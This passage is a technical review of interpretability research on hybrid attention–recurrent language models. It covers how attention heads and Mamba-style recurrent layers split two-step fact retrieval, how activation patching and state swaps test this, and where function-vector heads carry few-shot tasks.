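Editing the state directly would be a good way to study that influence. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) changed the behaviour of Mamba and RWKV, two purely recurrent models, by adding a vector to their states. In a hybrid, researchers could compute the average difference between states from German and French instructions and add it to one recurrent layer at a time. They could then see at which layers this changes the language of the answer without changing the word it contains.

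## Following one two-step lookup through a hybrid

Swapping a whole cache or a whole state shows which memory a fact comes from, but not which layers retrieve it or in what order. Kaan Kale, Oguzhan Baser and Sriram Vishwanath traced those steps in *The Key Handoff* (September 2026), using questions that take two lookups to answer. In the hybrids they studied most closely, recurrent layers help supply the name to search for, and a few attention heads then retrieve the fact that goes with it. This is the clearest case so far of a retrieval mechanism split across layer types. In four of seven hybrids, the recurrent layers after the last attention layer also do a weaker lookup of their own.

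### Copying one token's state between two stories

In one prompt, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to retrieve her name before it can look up her location. Kale and colleagues call this name the key, which is different from the key vector of an attention layer. If an attention head does the second lookup, the name has to be in the head's query.

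Suppose the final token's residual stream at some layer already leads to the right answer. It could contain the name, the answer itself, or a pointer to the line of the prompt where the answer is. Within one prompt these are hard to tell apart, because all three lead to the same word. The researchers therefore copied the final token's state from one story (the donor) into another (the recipient), where the three lead to different places:

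| | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the pen? |
| Correct answer | office | bedroom |
| Alice | office, on line 14 | garden |
| Bob | | kitchen, on line 14 |
| Carol | | hall |

They copied the residual stream at the input of one layer into the recipient, which ran the remaining layers with its own memory of the earlier tokens. If the copied state contains the answer, "office" should become more likely. If it contains the name, the later layers should look up Alice in the recipient's facts, and "garden" should become more likely. If it contains a pointer to line 14, "kitchen" should become more likely. The recipient gives no location for the ball's owner, so the later layers could not find a location from a state that contained only the word "ball".

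With Δ(c) for the change in the logit of place c when the donor's state replaces the recipient's, the three effects are

```
key effect       =  Δ(garden)  − Δ(hall)
position effect  =  Δ(kitchen) − Δ(hall)
answer effect    =  Δ(office)  − Δ(hall)
```

None of the three explanations predicts "hall", so it serves as a reference. Suppose the copied state raises "garden" by 2.0, "kitchen" by 1.2, and "office" and "hall" by 0.9 each. The rise in "hall" must come from something general, such as a state that favours all places. Subtracting that rise leaves a key effect of 1.1, a position effect of 0.3 and an answer effect of zero. Without the subtraction, the state would also seem to carry the answer "office". Across the pairs, the three recipient places rotate through the key, position and reference roles, so a place the model happens to favour cannot produce a key effect by itself.

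A model could plausibly use a pointer to a position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used similar pairs of prompts to study how nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In Gemma 2 2B, the position of the clause determined the answer when the clause was near either end of a list of 20 such clauses. In the middle, position explained only about a fifth of the answers, and the model relied more on the words themselves.

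The ball story is an illustration. Most of Kale and colleagues' prompts linked three-letter codes to other codes and finally to a number, or used names and apartment numbers. Only the tests of recurrent memory used objects, owners and places. Every prompt had 17 facts, and most experiments used 200 generated stories.

### Where the name turns into an answer

Kale and colleagues repeated the copy at the input of every layer in twelve models. Five were recurrent hybrids that alternate layer types, two were Falcon-H1 models that run attention and Mamba-2 side by side, and five had attention in every layer. One model failed the accuracy requirement on the second task, which left 23 depth profiles.

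In all 23, the key effect was largest at the input of the layer across which the answer effect then rose most. In the five alternating hybrids, this was always an attention layer. The key effect fell across that layer, by an amount that varied widely between models. These figures are for the three-letter codes, with layers counted from 0:

| Model | Layer with the largest step | Key effect at its input | Share lost across the layer | Attention layers left |
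|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 40 of 52 | 1.13 | 155% | 0 |
| Granite-H-Micro | 35 of 40 | 1.07 | 129% | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 33 of 52 | 1.06 | 85% | 1 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 29 of 38 | 0.83 | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 of 28 | 0.90 | 49% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 1.05 | 24% | 15 |

(A loss above 100% means that the key's place ended up below the reference.)

The name is still in the state after the attention layer, although the paper describes the fall as the layer "spending" the key. In all twelve models, a linear probe on that state could still pick the right name out of three with 62% to 86% accuracy. The last two columns suggest that the fall depends on how many attention layers remain. A copied name can only help if a later layer can look it up, so the effect disappears when no attention layers remain and mostly survives when many do. The key effect therefore measures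 both what the state contains and how well the rest of the model can use the name.

To find out which layers turn the name into an answer, the researchers added up every rise in the answer effect and calculated what share occurred across attention layers. In Nemotron-H-8B, the share was 95%, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers. The other 24 are Mamba-2 layers, and the rest of the model's 52 layers are MLPs. In the other alternating hybrids, attention's share was between 88% and 96%. A recurrent layer above the copied state could also do the lookup, because it still has its normal memory of the recipient's facts, so the test's design does not favour attention.

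Hybrids also seem to concentrate this step in fewer layers. The rise was spread over the equivalent of about two attention layers in the alternating hybrids and three to eight in the models with attention in every layer. However, each alternating hybrid has only two attention layers in the range of depths where the step occurs, which may explain the difference.

Attention probably does the first lookup as well. In Nemotron-H-8B, a probe can first read the name at layer 29, an attention layer, before the key effect peaks at layer 40. In all five alternating hybrids, the probe's accuracy rose most across an attention layer. Picking one layer at random in each model would give this result about once in 40,000 tries, or once in 3,000 if the two Nemotron-H models, which have attention in the same places, count as one.

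The copied state also carries some positional information. Nemotron-H-8B had a position effect of 0.36 at layer 40, about a third of its key effect. When the key and the line number led to different places, the place indicated by the key ranked first among seven candidates in only 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. When Kale and colleagues kept the donor fixed and moved Alice to a new place in the recipient, that place ranked first in 86% of cases.

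Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 also showed this preference for names over positions, so it isn't specific to hybrids. The two effects were about equal in Qwen2.5-7B, and position had the stronger effect in the 14-billion-parameter version on the three-letter codes.

### Eight attention heads and what they read

Kale and colleagues then looked inside the attention layer that does the most work in each of three hybrids. Every one of these layers has 32 heads. They ranked the heads by activation patching on separate examples, chose the top eight, and ran two kinds of test:

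- *Injection.* Run the recipient normally, but give the eight heads the outputs they had when the donor's state was present. If "garden" gains as much as before, these heads are enough to produce the effect.
- *Clamping.* Copy in the donor's whole state, but hold some heads at their normal outputs. The effect that survives must have taken another route.

The table gives the share of the original effect that remained. Each range covers two versions of the test, one that changes the recipient's facts and one that changes the donor's key.

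| Model and layer | Eight heads injected | Eight heads clamped | All 32 heads clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B, layer 40 | 98–104% | 8–16% | about 0% |
| Granite-H-Micro, layer 35 | 69–75% | 32–40% | about 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, layer 33 | 93–96% | 22–23% | 36–39% |

In all three models, the chosen heads beat every random set of eight. Nemotron 3 Nano keeps part of the effect with all heads clamped because another attention layer, layer 42, can repeat the lookup. Granite-H-Micro spreads the lookup over more heads.

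In another control, the researchers set all the heads' outputs to their values from the donor story, where Alice was in the office. This removed most of the effect, so the heads look up the name in the recipient's facts rather than just passing on an answer from the donor.

That is close to what an induction head does, except that the name comes from an earlier lookup rather than the current token. It also agrees with Bick and colleagues' finding that retrieval in Zamba2 depends on a few attention heads. But Kale and colleagues chose these heads by their effect on the answer, not by their attention patterns. Scoring the heads on repeated random tokens and on a needle test would show whether the usual searches for induction and retrieval heads would have found them.

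### How recurrent layers supply the name

The researchers then tested where these heads get the name. They used two donor stories that had the same answer on the same line but different keys, Alice and Bob. While the model processed the Alice story, they replaced the final-token output of certain recurrent layers with the output from the Bob story. They let the run continue up to the attention layer and copied the resulting state into a recipient story where Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen.

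If the recurrent outputs carry the name, the lookup should move from the garden to the kitchen. Kale and colleagues measured the two halves of that change separately:

```
Bob's lookup created      =  Bob's key effect after the swap   / Bob's key effect from Bob's own state
Alice's lookup remaining  =  Alice's key effect after the swap / Alice's key effect from Alice's own state
```

They swapped the recurrent layers that had raised the key effect most in a separate test, then the same number of nearby recurrent layers that had barely changed it:

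| Model | Layers swapped | Bob's lookup created | Alice's lookup remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 3 chosen | 31% | 10% |
| | 3 comparison | 26% | 72% |
| Granite-H-Micro | 3 chosen | 17% | 8% |
| | 3 comparison | 2% | 99% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 chosen | 51% | 30% |
| | 4 comparison | 2% | 100% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1 chosen | 39% | 70% |
| | 1 comparison | 0% | 98% |

The chosen layers clearly matter for finding Alice. Swapping them between donors with the same key but different answers left the lookup intact, so the loss is not due to general damage. But the swap creates at most half of Bob's lookup, so the heads need other information as well. In Nemotron-H-8B, the comparison layers created almost as much of Bob's lookup as the chosen layers did, so the two sets differ clearly only in the loss of Alice's lookup.

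The models also distribute this job differently across layers. In Granite-H-Micro, swapping layer 24 alone had nearly the full effect, while in Nemotron-H-8B and Nemotron 3 Nano the effect was spread over several layers.

The paper's claim that recurrent layers "carry" the key to attention is slightly misleading, because the residual stream would carry the name forward anyway. The recurrent layers add something that the attention heads need, perhaps a version of the name that the heads can use as a query. Some of the chosen layers come before the attention layer where the name first becomes readable and others come after it, so the swap doesn't show which layers compute the name and which only strengthen it.

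In Nemotron 3 Nano, the key effect falls across attention layer 33, recovers mostly at recurrent layer 37, and falls again across attention layer 42. The researchers first removed the name from the recurrent outputs before layer 33 so that later layers could not reuse it. Replacing layer 37's output as well removed 64% of the lookup that survived at layer 42, while replacing layer 39's output removed none. Restoring layer 37's normal output recovered 57% of the loss.

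### The same division in a one-step lookup

Zeng and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Qwen3.5-9B on a simple dictionary task, where the question names the word to look up. They had already shown that replacing the output of three recurrent layers at the last token changes which entry attention layer 19 reads. Two further tests show how this happens.

They calculated layer 19's attention with either its queries or its keys taken from a run without those three recurrent layers. The right dictionary entry got the most attention in only about half of the prompts with the altered queries, but in all of them with the altered keys. The recurrent layers just before layer 19 therefore mainly affect the queries it uses to look up an entry, not the keys those queries are matched against.

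They also ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token and copied the state of the three recurrent layers from the first prompt to the second. When the model finished the second prompt, it answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the input to these layers at the last token had no effect. The recurrent state already holds the word the question asked about, and the layers read it out when the attention layer uses it.

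Zeng and colleagues also moved these layers between models. Granite 4.0 1B answered 1% of the questions correctly without the recurrent layers that guide its lookup, and 92% when layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B replaced them, connected by fitted linear maps. With a linear map alone it answered 24%, so the maps do not account for most of the improvement. The two models come from different developers and use different recurrent layers (Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet), which suggests that recurrent layers play this role in more than one family of hybrids.

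The layout changes with model size, though. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group of recurrent layers guides three attention layers. In the 27- and 35-billion-parameter models, no single group can redirect the answer, because different groups guide different attention layers.

### Exchanging a stored fact after the last attention layer

In the hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested, between two and eight recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. If one of these layers looks up a fact, it can use only its own state. A Mamba-2 state stores values under keys and returns those that match a query, so this lookup is possible in principle.

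The test changes what the state stores and nothing else. The model reads a test prompt, and at its final token the researchers replace the states of all recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The new states come from one of two other prompts, which differ only in where Alice and Bob are:

| | Test prompt | Control memory | Exchanged memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | garden | garden | kitchen |
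| Bob | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? (Alice's) | Where is the cup? (Carol's) | Where is the cup? (Carol's) |
| Answer | garden | hall | hall |

The current token, the question and the residual stream entering these layers still come from the test prompt. If the layers look up Alice in their state, the exchanged memory should favour "kitchen". If they only repeat the answer to the prompt that built that state, both memories should favour "hall" equally.

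Now let Δ(c) be the logit of place c with the exchanged memory minus its logit with the control memory. Any disturbance from installing another prompt's memory should affect both runs and cancel out. Kale and colleagues required "kitchen" to gain on both other places:

```
gain over the memory prompt's answer  =  Δ(kitchen) − Δ(hall)
gain over the test prompt's answer    =  Δ(kitchen) − Δ(garden)
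```

Raising e to the power of an average gain gives the factor by which the exchange multiplies the odds of "kitchen" against the other place:

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Odds against "hall" | Odds against "garden" | Stories where both rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | × 2.0 | × 2.7 | 100% |
| Granite-H-Small | 4 | × 1.5 | × 1.7 | 99% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 8 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 | 99% |
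| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | × 1.2 | × 1.3 | 91% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 4 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | no effect |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | no effect |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | no effect |

The effects in the first four models are small but very consistent, and they appeared again in all four on 200 new stories written as a paragraph. In Nemotron-H-8B, swapping two places the question did not ask about changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06. The layers therefore respond specifically to Alice's location rather than to just any change in the facts.

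These layers could still be looking up a line number, because the exchanged memory keeps Alice's fact on the same line. To test this, the researchers moved the facts to different lines without changing who was where. For example, the fact that Carol is in the hall might now be on Alice's old line, and the fact that Alice is in the kitchen on another. This memory multiplied the odds of Alice's place relative to the place now on her old line by 1.9 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.4 in Granite-H-Small. In both models, Alice's place gained more than the other place in 98% of stories, so the lookup depends mainly on the name.

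It is unclear why only some hybrids do this. RecurrentGemma's state is a vector that each token updates element by element, so it has no stored pairs for a query to match. But having a state that can store pairs is evidently not enough, because the other two models without an effect use Mamba-2, which has one. One of those two is Nemotron Nano 12B v2, and Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which was pruned and distilled from it, does show the effect.

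The effect also depends on the kind of fact. When room numbers replaced the places, it vanished in Nemotron-H-8B and became much weaker in Granite-H-Small. The length of the answer is not the reason, because single-token numbers did not restore the effect and numbers written as words helped very little.

### Why other studies found no retrieval through recurrence

This finding is compatible with two earlier results that seem to contradict it, mainly because the odds can change without changing the answer. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removing all attention heads reduced needle retrieval to zero. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, models with only their recurrent state failed nearly every lookup.

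Suppose the last attention layer has put "garden" 4 logits ahead of "kitchen", making "garden" about 55 times as likely. Multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 lowers that ratio to about 20, and the model still answers "garden". Afendulev and colleagues always took the most likely token and counted an answer as right only if its first word matched exactly, so a shift of this size would not change their scores.

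Kale and colleagues saw the same thing in their own models. In normal operation, the exchange changed the odds but not which place usually ranked first. When they left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, "garden" lost its lead, and the share of stories in which the place in the exchanged memory ranked first rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, 11 in Granite-H-Small, 4.4 in Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and 1.4 in Nemotron 3 Nano. These recurrent layers can therefore sometimes determine the answer, but attention has usually done so before they run.

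The interventions also differ. Emptying the KV cache or zeroing every head disrupts computation well before the late recurrent layers. In a two-step question, this could prevent the model from working out the name, leaving those layers without what they need for the lookup. Kale and colleagues left the earlier computation intact and changed only what the late states stored. Their result shows that the late layers can look something up when they receive a suitable query, but it doesn't show that they could answer the question without attention.

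The tasks and models differ too. Afendulev and colleagues used dictionaries that paired short arbitrary words, and the late lookup seems to depend on what kind of value the state holds. None of their nine models is among the seven in the memory-exchange test. Only RecurrentGemma-9B appears in both that test and Michalak and Abreu's study, and neither found any retrieval through its recurrent layers. No model has yet given conflicting results.

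The state-swap experiment could directly test whether Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent layers do a weak lookup. The model always took its word from the cache, but a weak lookup should still make the logit of "tide" higher with a state from a context that pairs "fox" with "tide" than with a state from a context that pairs "fox" with another word. Nobody appears to have reported that measurement.

Even in Nemotron-H-8B, the late lookup contributes little to ordinary accuracy. Replacing the final-token outputs of all five late recurrent layers with their averages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, from 69.8% to 67.3%, while doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6 points. The claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention is therefore nearly right about the answers these models give, although their recurrent layers also do some retrieval.

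### Generated facts and unmatched models

Kale and colleagues tested the models only on short lists of generated facts, given as plain text without a chat format. To be included, a model had to answer at least 60% of the unmodified questions correctly. Both Zamba2 models fell short, so the method couldn't be used to check Bick and colleagues' results on that family. The late lookup might well be weaker in a long document, where the two facts might be thousands of tokens apart and worded less uniformly, and the late recurrent states would have much more to store.

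The interventions also change only the final token. They show a split between supplying the name "Alice" and looking it up, but not how the model prepared the facts for that lookup. When the model read "Alice is in the garden", some layer had to connect the place with the name, as a previous-token head does in the standard induction circuit. In a hybrid, an attention head or a recurrent layer could do this, and the experiments don't show which.

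The models are not matched in training or size either. Nemotron-H-8B, for example, might show a stronger late lookup than Granite-H-Small because of its training rather than because it has one more recurrent layer at the end. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* trains 340-million-parameter hybrids with attention in different places, along with full-attention and linear-attention models for comparison. Repeating the memory exchange on a more controlled set like this would show whether moving the last attention layer changes how much the recurrent layers after it look up.

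## Heads that carry the task in few-shot prompts

Retrieval is hard for recurrent layers partly because they have to select what to keep before they process the question. Few-shot prompts are easier in this respect because every example shows the same task. In "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a recurrent layer could encode that the task is to give opposites well before it reaches "early". Recurrent layers might therefore handle a larger share of task identification than of retrieval.

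In full-attention models, function-vector heads carry the task. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for these heads in two recurrent hybrids and found them mainly in the attention layers. However, their main test may not work on Mamba-2 layers, so the result for one of the two hybrids is hard to interpret.

### Turning examples into a vector

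The patching score from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* uses a head's average output over many prompts for one task. The words differ between prompts, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, including the task. If the task is giving opposites, a shuffled prompt might be "hot → short, tall → cold, early →", and a head scores highly if patching in its average makes "late" more likely. The function vector v is the sum of the averages of the highest-scoring heads:

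```
ā_h       = mean output of head h at the last token, over prompts that show the task
score(h)  = p(right answer, with ā_h as head h's output) − p(right answer),  on shuffled prompts
v         = Σ ā_h, over the highest-scoring heads
```

The researchers add the vector v to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, such as "simple →", about a third of the way through the layers. If v carries the task, the model should answer "complex".

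In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, adding the sum of ten heads' outputs raised average accuracy on six tasks without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. The test covered only questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5%, so it matters which heads go into the sum. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When asked to complete "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the model gave the opposite 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

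The vector has much less effect in late layers, so it seems to specify the task, and later layers still have to compute the answer.

At the last token, the ten heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples. In an early Jamba model, 12 heads likewise attended mostly to the labels of example film reviews, so they could be function-vector heads rather than induction heads.

### Overlap with induction heads

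In the full-attention models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score. The overlap was 5–15% in five models and zero in the rest. Induction heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and function-vector heads tended to be slightly deeper.

The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. This overlap can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads without regard to their function-vector scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. The extra loss came mostly from heads that scored high on both, so their main comparison ablated each kind of head while sparing the top heads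 of the other kind. It showed that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, except in the smallest model (70 million parameters), where the two kinds mattered about equally.

They ranked function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so the result does not depend on heads that suit one task. The result also means that finding induction heads in a hybrid's attention layers is not enough to show where the hybrid carries a few-shot task.

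### What counts as a head in a recurrent layer

Wang, Tse and Zhu applied the same scoring to six models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two were full-attention models (Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), two were purely recurrent (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two were hybrids. Zamba2 adds an attention layer after every six Mamba-2 layers. Hymba runs sliding-window attention and Mamba side by side in every layer and averages their outputs.

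They treated each head of a recurrent layer like an attention head and scored its output at the last token. Mamba layers are not divided into heads, so a whole Mamba layer counted as one. This makes the head counts very uneven:

| Model | Attention heads | Recurrent heads | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymba-1.5B | 800 | 32 | 96% |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 192 | 2,368 | 7.5% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0 | 48 | 0% |
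| Mamba-2 1.3B | 0 | 3,072 | 0% |

A concentration of top-ranked heads in attention would be much more informative in Zamba2 than in Hymba, where most of the top-ranked heads would be attention heads even if the ranking were random. The units also differ in size, because replacing a Mamba "head" changes the layer's entire recurrent output, while replacing a Mamba-2 head changes a sixty-fourth of it.

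### How much the examples help

Before looking inside the models, Wang, Tse and Zhu measured how much each one learned from examples. They used 17 word tasks, such as opposites, translations and capital cities, and 16 text tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. They also ran the text tasks with consistently swapped labels (for instance, "non-hate" as the right answer for hateful text), so that models had to learn the mapping from the prompt. The table shows the gain from 16 correct examples, in points of F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100 here:

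| Model | Word tasks | Text tasks | Text tasks, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.2 | 14.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.5 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Hymba-1.5B | 37.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 37.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 48.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 40.2 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Examples helped all the models a lot on word tasks, including Mamba and Mamba-2, which have no attention. Recurrent layers can therefore carry a simple task from the examples to the question. On ordinary text tasks, examples barely helped Zamba2, Mamba or Mamba-2, so there was little improvement for any head to explain. The results with swapped labels show that even these models can learn an unfamiliar mapping from examples.

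### Steering and ablating the heads

Wang, Tse and Zhu then tested the top 2% to 20% of heads in two ways. In the steering test, they gave the model a question without examples and added each chosen head's average output for the task to its output at the last token. This differs slightly from the original method, which adds one combined vector at a single layer. In the ablation test, they gave the model examples but replaced each chosen head's output at the last token with its average over all tasks of the same type. As a control, they did the same with random heads outside the top 20%.

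Steering gave these results on word tasks:

| Model | Effect of steering the top heads |
|---|---|
| Mamba | Clear improvement, with the middle layers important |
| Mamba-2 | Hardly any improvement |
| Hymba | Large improvement from attention heads, small from Mamba, largest from both |
| Zamba2 | Large improvement from attention heads, small from Mamba-2 |

The researchers conclude that function-vector heads in the attention layers are mainly responsible for few-shot learning in hybrids, whether the two layer types alternate or run side by side. When they steered one layer at a time, attention layers again had the largest effect in both hybrids, especially the middle attention layers of Zamba2.

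The result for pure Mamba-2 complicates this conclusion. That model learns word tasks from examples nearly as well as Mamba does, and it has no attention, so its recurrent layers must carry the task. Yet steering them barely helps. A weak response from the Mamba-2 layers in Zamba2 could mean that attention carries the task instead, or just that this test can't detect how Mamba-2 layers carry it. The experiment shows that Zamba2's attention heads can supply the task, but it doesn't rule out that the recurrent layers do too.

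Hymba is better evidence that attention takes over, because steering works on pure Mamba but has little effect on Hymba's Mamba layers. However, the two models also differ in training data, and Hymba averages its attention and Mamba outputs, which halves the contribution of each.

### Why Mamba-2 might not respond

Ablating the top heads hurt Mamba-2 about as much as it hurt other models. Its top heads evidently matter, but their average outputs are not enough to make the model do the task. Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that each Mamba-2 head is too narrow to hold much information about a task.

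Yin and Steinhardt's results give this idea some support. Their highest function-vector scores came from two Pythia models with unusually wide heads for their size, 256 and 128 numbers. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, whose heads are 80 wide, adding the function vector did not restore few-shot accuracy. Narrow heads alone don't explain this failure, because adding the vector restored most of the accuracy in the GPT-2 models, whose heads are only 64 wide, the usual width in Mamba-2.

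There are at least two other possible explanations. Mamba-2 could spread the task over so many heads that even the top fifth carries too little of it. Alternatively, the steering may have been applied before Mamba-2 normalises its heads' combined output and writes it to the residual stream, in which case the normalisation would have counteracted some of the added signal. Adding the same averages directly to the residual stream, as in the original method, would avoid this problem.

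### An important first layer in Hymba

Ablating some of Hymba's supposedly unimportant heads hurt performance more than ablating the top-ranked heads on its Mamba side. To investigate, Wang, Tse and Zhu replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, in prompts with correct examples. On word tasks, the Mamba part of the first layer always mattered most.

An early recurrent layer can be essential just because later layers need its version of the current word, so this result doesn't establish that the recurrent side carries the task. In Zeng and colleagues' dictionary test, zeroing only the first recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B cut accuracy to 5% for this reason. The same explanation would fit Hymba, where the average would erase the information about which word the model has to translate or find the opposite of.

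### Different heads for longer texts

Steering was much less effective on text tasks, where results fluctuated and steering the recurrent side of either hybrid consistently lowered performance. In Zamba2, the drop was large enough that steering both sides together did worse than steering random heads, although steering only the attention heads still helped.

Steering also hurt Qwen2.5, a full-attention model that gained more from examples on these tasks than any other model, so the effect is not specific to hybrids. Function vectors may be a poor account of tasks in which the model has to interpret a passage.

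Wang, Tse and Zhu also report that most models use largely different heads for the two types of task. If 20% of the heads were picked at random for each type, the two selections would overlap by about 20%. The overlap at that level was close to chance in four of the six models (19–23%) and higher in Hymba (30%). Among the top 2% of heads, the overlap in the two hybrids was about 18–19%, well above the 2% expected by chance, so a few heads seem to serve both types.

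The paper singles out Mamba as an exception because its two sets overlap completely at the 4% level. But Mamba has only 48 "heads", each a whole layer, so the top 4% is a single layer. At 20%, the sets share three of nine layers. The rankings may also be noisy, since they come from 25 prompts per task and one random seed.

### A task stored in the recurrent state

The heads' outputs at the last token show only what a recurrent layer reads from its state. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) studied the state itself in Mamba-2.8B, a first-generation Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They ran it on 32 examples of each of six word tasks, including opposites and English–French translation, and saved the states.

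They then gave the model a new prompt with a few examples and compared its state at a layer halfway through the model with the saved states. With only two examples in the new prompt, the most similar saved state reliably came from the same task. This alone is weak evidence that the state holds the task's rule, because states also clustered by task for tasks that the model could not learn. The similarity may reflect the kind of words in the prompt.

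In a second, more convincing experiment, Pióro and colleagues averaged the new prompt's state with the retrieved one and let the model continue from the result. Accuracy improved, especially when the new prompt had few examples. Averaging the states from eight separate sets of four examples worked about as well as reading all 32 examples in sequence. Such averaging would weaken any single stored fact, but it preserves the task, which all the sets have in common.

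One preliminary trial mixed a state from counting in English with a state from English–French translation. The model followed "fourteen" with "quinze", the French for fifteen, as if it had combined the two tasks.

A model without attention has to pass nearly everything it learns from the examples through its recurrent state, so these results show what a state can carry. A hybrid can also attend to the examples directly, so it may not use its state in this way.

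### Do these heads follow the retrieval heads?

On word tasks, the attention-head findings seem to carry over to hybrids, at least in part. In both hybrids, the attention heads supply the task more effectively than the recurrent heads do. But the evidence is weaker than for retrieval, where removing all attention made hybrids fail almost completely, because Wang, Tse and Zhu ablated at most a fifth of the heads, and only at the last token.

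Recurrent layers probably also do more in few-shot tasks than in retrieval. Steering both the attention and recurrent parts of Hymba worked better than steering attention alone, and purely recurrent models learn word tasks well. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, the recurrent state largely determined whether a model followed an instruction to answer in French. A few-shot translation prompt has a similar purpose, but it uses examples whose answers an attention head can read. None of the tasks in that study used worked examples, so it is unclear whether attention or the recurrent state would have more influence with such a prompt.

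The state-swap method could settle this. Researchers could take the KV cache from a prompt with examples of opposites and the recurrent state from one with examples of English–French translation, then ask the model to complete "hot →":

| Answer | Source of the task |
|---|---|
| cold | KV cache, read by attention heads |
| chaud | recurrent state |
| froid (French for "cold") | both, combined |

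Researchers could then ablate the function-vector heads in the attention layers. If the model's answer changed from "cold" to "chaud", the state would already have held a usable version of the task, and attention would only have been overriding it.

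## How the mix of layers shapes retrieval heads during training

Most of the hybrids in the experiments so far are released models, which differ in training data and training length. Several teams have therefore trained small models that differ only in their layers, and some tracked individual heads through training. In most of these models, the full-attention layers end up doing the long-range retrieval. The other layers affect how soon the full-attention layers learn to do this, but it is less clear whether a delay does lasting harm.

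### Differences between released models

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists the size and training of several well-known models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (10²³ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma | 9B | 2 trillion | 1.0 |
| Falcon-H1 | 7B | 12 trillion | 5.5 |
| Nemotron-H | 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3 (full attention) | 8B | 36 trillion | 17.3 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 7B | 6 trillion | 2.6 |
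| Olmo 3 (full attention) | 7B | 6 trillion | 2.6 |

Qwen 3 was trained on 18 times as many tokens as RecurrentGemma, so comparing their heads gives only weak evidence about the effect of architecture. The two Olmo models are a much better pair to compare because they match in all three columns.

Ai2, which develops both models, compared the hybrid's predictions with Olmo 3's token by token. The hybrid's advantage was largest on content words, especially adjectives and adverbs, and smaller on most function words. It disappeared on closing brackets, though not on opening ones, and nearly disappeared on repeated phrases. Induction heads predict repeated phrases, so the hybrid seems to copy about as well as Olmo 3 with fewer full-attention layers. But this is only one pair of models, and prediction loss doesn't show which heads do the copying.

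### Seven models with the same training

Qiao and colleagues ran the most complete matched comparison. They trained a full-attention model and six hybrids that alternate full attention with another kind of layer in a 1:1 ratio. Three hybrids use sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three use Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They trained each design at four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters without embeddings, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The texts were up to 16,000 tokens long.

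To keep the parameter counts close, the team shrank the recurrent states and removed the short convolutions from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. These recurrent layers are therefore weaker than those in released hybrids. In a check at the smallest size, the convolution improved Gated DeltaNet's long-context perplexity early in training (80.8 with it, 91.4 without), but by the end perplexity was slightly worse with it (11.4 against 11.0).

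Most retrieval failures don't show up in average loss, so they also used LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on tokens that benefit from distant text. A token counts if Llama-3.1-8B predicts it well with the whole document and at least 2 nats worse with only a nearby chunk. In their test set of long government reports, about 78 tokens in 13,300 qualify.

For both measures, they fitted a curve to each architecture, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

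```
L(N, D) = a N^(−α) + b D^(−β)
```

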